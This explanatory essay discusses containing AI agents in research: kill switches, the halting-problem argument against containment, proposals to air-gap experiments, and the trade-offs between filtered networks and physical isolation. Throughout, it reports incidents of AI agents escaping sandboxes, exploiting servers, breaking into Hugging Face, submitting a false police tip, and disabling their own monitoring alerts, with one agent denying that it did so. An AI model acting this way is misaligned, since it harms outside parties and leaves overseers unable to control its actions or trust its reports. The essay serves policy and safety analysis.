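The shutdown stops the model, but CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research process may keep running without new model output. A script the agent launched earlier could therefore continue unless the sandbox stops too. OpenAI has not published independent measurements of how well Control Room works.

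The 35 seconds also start only after a person or an automated system decides to stop the job. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the activity. The whole sequence could take just over an hour. That might have been fast enough to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, but an agent can send a password through an open connection in well under a second.

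Outside checks have begun, though mostly of claims that aren't about isolation. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert safeguards, whether strong tests can provoke such behavior, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. None of these questions is about whether the network rules or virtual machines would hold.

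Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

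OpenAI has since proposed that every company should demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass a set level of capability. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce this. It would measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published for its own models, so they would have trouble telling when a company had to give them a new safety case.

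### The argument that containment is impossible

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use a mathematical proof to argue that no amount of evidence could establish that a sufficiently intelligent machine is contained. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a version in 2021.

The proof relies on the *halting problem*. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will stop or run forever. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would solve this problem.

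1. Suppose a program called Harm(*R*, *D*) always finishes and correctly says whether running program *R* on input *D* will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* and then does something harmful.
3. Running *T* harms nobody by itself. HaltHarm therefore causes harm if *T* stops, and causes none if *T* runs forever.
4. Asking Harm about HaltHarm would then reveal whether *T* stops. Since no program can do this for every *T* and *I*, Harm can't exist.

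For example, *T* could search the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Nobody knows whether such a number exists. A perfect harm test would have to settle this famous mathematical question to decide whether HaltHarm is dangerous.

The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends on an unusual definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy both stops it from acting whenever its program would do harm and lets it act otherwise. A laboratory doesn't need to meet the second condition. It can block every outside connection if it is willing to lose the harmless ones too.

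Suppose the operators run HaltHarm in a sandbox with no outside connections and switch it off after an hour. They may never learn whether *T* would have stopped, but they don't need to know. If *T* does stop, the harmful instructions run but can't affect anything outside the sandbox. This protection depends on the sandbox working, which is an engineering question that the theorem doesn't address.

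The third step of the proof even relies on isolation, because running *T* is harmless only if *T* has no contact with the outside world. Alfonseca and colleagues also discuss putting a superintelligence in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. They object that complete isolation would give up the machine's enormous potential benefits, and that even a small communication channel would bring back some risk. These are serious practical objections, but they don't follow from the halting problem.

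Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that formal verification can't help, because it works only for restricted kinds of programs. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone could verify a superintelligence. The seL4 proofs avoid this difficulty because they apply to the kernel underneath, which only has to look up whether a request is allowed and doesn't have to predict what the program will do.

Yampolskiy points out in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the theorem is about a test that must work for every program, so it doesn't rule out showing that a particular one is safe. A weaker reply is that real computers have finite memory, which makes the halting problem solvable in principle. A computer with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so a program that runs for more than 2ⁿ steps must repeat a state and will never stop. But even 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms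 in the observable universe, so nobody could use this method on an AI model.

Other researchers have treated containment as an engineering problem. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) defines it as preventing an AI from tampering with its environment without authorization, while keeping the observations made during testing reliable. Reliable observations matter because an agent that can falsify its test results may persuade its operators to release it. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby, 2018) similarly describes containment as controlling what passes between an AI and people.

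Babcock and colleagues agreed that containing a superintelligent AI would be very challenging. They worried that competitive projects would find the measures others had proposed too burdensome and reject them, and argued that lighter measures could still reduce the risk. They also wanted researchers to build containment tools early, before the tools had to work perfectly the first time. Their *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) later gave advice on building sandboxes for intelligent programs. Neither paper conflicts with the theorem, because reducing a risk doesn't require a perfect test for harm.

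The theorem matters more when something has to leave the sandbox. If an agent submits a fix for the release pipeline, someone has to judge what the code will do in the outside world, and no automatic check can be right about every possible program. The laboratory can make the check easier by limiting what the agent can submit. If the agent can only choose one of three approved settings, for example, engineers can test all three before the run begins.

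## Should AI experiments be cut off from the internet by default?

Every agent that attacked an outside organization in 2026 had some path to the public internet. The simplest remedy is not to provide one. On October 13, several hundred scientists published an open letter asking laboratories to keep models offline by default if they can carry out cyberattacks. A default still allows exceptions, but the team that wants a connection has to justify it.

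### The open letter

The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* counts 463 names from 34 countries, while the Greek news site Infocom counts 499. The signatories want organizations that develop, deploy or test "cyber-capable" models to "initially default to air gapping" them. An international body would then set standards for containment methods that allow more access. Laboratories would have to report containment failures to that body, and the reports would eventually be public.

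The case for disconnection is that when a laboratory misjudges a model, it can harm outsiders who haven't agreed to take part in the experiment and may not know that it is happening. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was practicing on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information, but nobody had thought to prohibit submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered it on September 28, and the department called the delay "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. If the model had been using a stored copy of the page, the tip would not have reached the police.

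That case also suggests that the signatories chose too narrow a scope. A default limited to cyber-capable models might not have covered the run, because Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models and sending a false tip takes no hacking skill.

The recommendation also covers organizations that deploy models, so read literally it would take ordinary chat services offline. The signatories evidently expect some models to stay connected, since Infocom reports that they want each model's permissions to reflect how unpredictable its behavior is. Their argument is much stronger for training and testing, where a laboratory can often use stored web pages instead, than for a finished product whose customers need live information.

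Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI, as *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports. The signatories partly agree about the cause. They described some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. But bad engineering is also a reason to disconnect experiments from the internet, because a design with fewer network settings is safer if capable engineers keep getting those settings wrong.

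In a talk reported in Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty*, security entrepreneur Erik Vaughan proposed isolating potential targets of attack. He would take power grids, water systems, air traffic control and similar services off the public internet and keep AI out of their private networks. This would limit the worst damage from any attacker, whether or not a laboratory was involved. It wouldn't help organizations such as Hugging Face, which must stay online to serve their users.

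### Offline networks and air gaps

Reports of the letter differ on what an air gap is. dpa-AFX's definition includes "logical" isolation, which software can provide, while NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* describes models physically cut off from the internet. Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, describes dedicated machines with no physical connection to the internet or to other computer systems. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, told Alspach that such a gap "kind of isn't optional anymore".

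A laboratory could satisfy the looser definition with network rules alone, which is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

| Company | What it restricted in October 2026 | What it left in place | Type of isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Live internet access in all internal evaluations | The announced cutoff does not extend to training | An access restriction |
| OpenAI | Live internet access for frontier models in training | Remote control by researchers, and links for monitoring and authentication | A filtered network |

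Anthropic acted first, restricting internet access in its internal evaluations on October 9 after a wider review of its transcripts found more problems on live websites. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company moved some public evaluations offline and discontinued others. Anthropic also plans to move its internal agents to central infrastructure with stronger isolation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts internet access for internal AI agent tests*.

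OpenAI announced its policy two weeks later. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* points out that OpenAI's researchers still direct experiments remotely. The cluster therefore can't be fully air-gapped.

The best evidence for physically disconnecting experiments from the internet comes from OpenAI. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, the company says the model in the September lapse found a way out of the "offline world", its stored copy of the web. Isolation by filtering had therefore failed once before OpenAI strengthened it. With no cable to the outside, a wrong setting on the name-lookup server would not have given the model a way out.

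Both companies describe their restrictions as temporary. Anthropic will keep its cutoff until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. OpenAI will wait until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that it hasn't said what those safeguards would be. Without a test that a system could fail, outsiders will struggle to tell whether a company reconnected its models because they were safer or because a competitor was catching up.

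### The case for a controlled connection

Companies increasingly sell agents that browse websites and use applications for people, and stored pages are a poor substitute for live sites when testing some of that work. A stored page can show what a form looked like, but someone has to build a simulation to show what happens after an agent submits it. Live sites also change their layout, log users out and carry new prompt injections, and an agent that hasn't faced these problems in testing will first encounter them in a customer's account.

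There is also a safety argument for internet access, which is why AISI allowed it. If an offline test makes a model look less dangerous than it is, a laboratory might release the model with weak safeguards, and that mistake would harm the public as well as the laboratory.

A monitored gateway is meant to make experiments more realistic without giving them free access to the internet. Anthropic's October report describes several models, including Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5, getting around limits in the company's earlier web tools. The tools' filter failed because Anthropic had wrongly assumed that restricting the form of a request would restrict what the request could do. Anthropic has since changed the tools to detect and block unsafe behavior, and says the new tools blocked every case in the report when it tested them. That is encouraging, but the engineers knew those cases in advance.

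Some useful websites also can't be made read-only, because they need input to work. Claude Mythos Preview was using a university's public analysis tool when it hit an error, found a flaw in the server and ran its own commands there. A gateway that allows access to such a tool must screen each input.

The monitor needs protection as well. In early October, two OpenAI agents weakened monitoring during ordinary programming work. One disabled alerts to the security team, and the other removed its own monitor and then denied doing so. Clubic quotes OpenAI's finding that both had taken routine coding instructions as permission. The company had relied on the agents not to change a safeguard they could edit. The incidents are therefore evidence against monitors that an agent can edit, but not against gateways run from a separate account.

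Keeping experiments offline by default would make the remaining internet connections easier to supervise. Suppose the example cluster completes 10,000 one-hour runs a month, and 1 in 50 needs a live website. If every run is online, watching them all in real time would take more than 60 full-time staff. If only the 200 runs that need a website are online, one or two people could watch them all. They could still miss a harmful action, but they would have time to question anything that looked strange.

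### Adler's objection

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that separating AI data centers from the internet with a full air gap would essentially mean stationing research teams inside them, in Iowa or elsewhere. In UNN's fuller account of his remarks, *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, he calls this a huge overhead and questions whether the security benefits would justify it for a company acting alone.

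Adler has no obvious reason to play down the danger, since he co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that develops standards for controlling AI. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, he compares the Hugging Face break-in to a new airplane crashing during a test flight onto people who weren't even passengers.

His comparison points to a weakness in leaving the decision to each company. A company that disconnects its models bears all the delay, while much of the benefit goes to outsiders who will never know they were at risk. Companies will therefore tend to choose less isolation than would be best for everyone.

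A common rule would remove one drawback Adler describes, that a company that cuts off its experiments falls behind rivals that stay connected, but the inconvenience would remain. The rule would have to reach beyond the United States. Infocom reports that the model Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also got past the limits of a test sandbox and copied answers from GitHub. There is little sign of such a rule yet. NDTV reports that the Trump administration opposes binding regulation that could hinder innovation, and the European Union's technology chief has said its existing AI Act is enough to deal with rogue systems.

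Adler's point about location applies only to a physical air gap. OpenAI's filtered network avoids the problem by letting researchers work remotely. As a compromise, the SL5 draft extends the air-gapped network to secure research offices, so staff could live in an ordinary city but couldn't check an experiment from home.

### What isolation costs

The word "cost" covers several different burdens, and a filtered network avoids some of them.

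| Cost | Filtered offline network | Physical air gap |
|---|---|---|
| Slower research | Staff must approve and copy in new material | The same, and the material has to cross without a network connection |
| Less realistic tests | No live websites | No live websites |
| Duplicated infrastructure | Stored web pages and separate services | Separate machines, storage and workplaces as well |
| Staff | Can work remotely | Must work at a connected site |

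**Slower research.** OpenAI has not quantified the cost of its new security standards or the delays they caused. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold after the two-week pause. The September lapse led to another pause, which lasted eleven days. Anthropic also paused some training and moved teams from their usual jobs until they met security criteria, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). These delays are a poor measure of how much isolation slows research, because they came from repairing isolation that had failed. A laboratory that had disconnected its experiments earlier might have avoided some of them.

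The continuing burden comes from what researchers need to bring in. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer, also quoted by UNN, said that training uses many outside resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers constantly build, change and test the environments. The engineer said a laboratory cannot simply put a model in a sandbox, but *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that the same engineer considers the problem tractable.

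**Less realistic tests.** Infocom says it is still uncertain whether stored pages and simulations will train models as well as the open web. Anthropic's discontinued evaluations are a more definite loss, because the company can no longer use them to compare new models with old ones.

A full air gap requires duplicate infrastructure, and laboratories already pay for some of it. Anthropic reports that its cyber tests ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. That separation protected Anthropic but not the outside organizations that its models broke into. A full air gap would also stop a laboratory from shifting idle machines between offline and connected work. Suppose each kind of work needs up to 80 servers at its busiest, but the two together never need more than 120. One shared pool would need 120 servers, while two separate pools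 would need 160, a third more.

OpenAI has also set aside "substantial compute" for continuous attacks on its own defenses, but hasn't said how much. With an air gap, it would probably need less compute for this, since there would be fewer connected services to attack.

Adler doesn't estimate what it would cost to move researchers or how many would quit. Security clearances are a separate expense, and they are necessary only when the work involves government secrets. An air gap requires people to work at a terminal inside the network, but a laboratory can disconnect its machines without having the government investigate its staff or adopting the rest of a SCIF's rules.

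### Secrecy and outside checks

If a laboratory adopts those rules, fewer people can see what it is doing. Transformer describes the danger that insiders with privileged access to unrestricted models might hand the weights to a foreign government or direct a model to carry out a massive cyberattack. Compartments reduce the number of people who could do this, but also the number of colleagues who might notice, and they leave knowledge of the most capable models with a small group.

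Outsiders and employees have provided important information about AI risks. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, first disclosed the July intrusion. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* describes a later Axios report on unreleased models that drew on more than two dozen sources. Several employees of frontier companies told Axios they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. If this work were classified, an employee who described it to a reporter could be committing a crime.

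Better containment makes this problem worse in one way, because only the laboratory knows when an air gap has stopped an agent from attacking another company. If the attack had reached the company, the victim might have detected it and told the public. The signatories' demand for incident reports is therefore an important part of their proposal, since the reports would give outsiders evidence that a model was dangerous even when the air gap worked.

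The usual reply is that a closed facility can admit cleared auditors and embedded evaluators. Companies have already accepted a version of this, with Apollo's staff working inside OpenAI and METR investigating at Anthropic. People on site can read raw logs, question engineers and watch a shutdown drill, which outsiders with ordinary access to a model can't do. A closed facility with good auditors could easily be better supervised than an open office without them.

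However, someone has to decide which auditors get in. Until October 11, the Trump administration blocked US laboratories from giving AISI early access to their models for safety testing. If evaluators also needed American clearances, a foreign institute would need US government permission for its staff as well as its access to models. The reply also does little about the concentration of knowledge, since a few auditors who can't discuss what they saw don't help university researchers check a result or build on it.

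Auditors would be more useful if they could choose what to inspect and could publish unfavorable findings after removing genuine secrets. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI includes a protection for publishing such findings. A laboratory that isolates its machines can also publish how many containment failures it had, which type of boundary failed and how long detection took, without revealing its weights or research methods.

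### Evidence that would change the answer

The incidents of 2026 justify keeping training and tests of dangerous abilities offline by default, with exceptions for runs that need a live site. The case for physically disconnecting a whole research organization is weaker, because a well-built filtered network might stop the same failures at a lower cost.

More test attacks on filtered networks would help settle that second question. OpenAI's own agents found no easy route out that its monitors would have missed. If outside testers found a usable route, Adler's overhead would look much more reasonable, at least for the most dangerous runs. If stronger models kept failing to find one, a physical gap would add less protection.

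Supporters of disconnection should accept more live internet access if gateways withstand similar tests, including new attacks in which the agent starts with full control of its sandbox.

People who want realistic tests need to know whether offline results predict online ones. To find out, a laboratory could give a model the same harmless browsing tasks on stored pages and on live pages through a gateway. If the model solves about half the tasks, the laboratory would need roughly 1,600 attempts at separate tasks in each setting for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. Similar scores would suggest that most browsing tests can stay offline. They would be weaker evidence about cyber tests, which are too dangerous to run live for comparison.

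Adler's argument depends on how much an air gap slows research, which a company could measure. One team could work on an air-gapped network for three months while a similar team used a filtered one, and the company could compare how many experiments each completed. A company would struggle to justify leaving outsiders exposed to avoid a 5 percent slowdown. If the air-gapped team completed only half as many experiments, few companies would accept an air gap unless their competitors had to accept one too.
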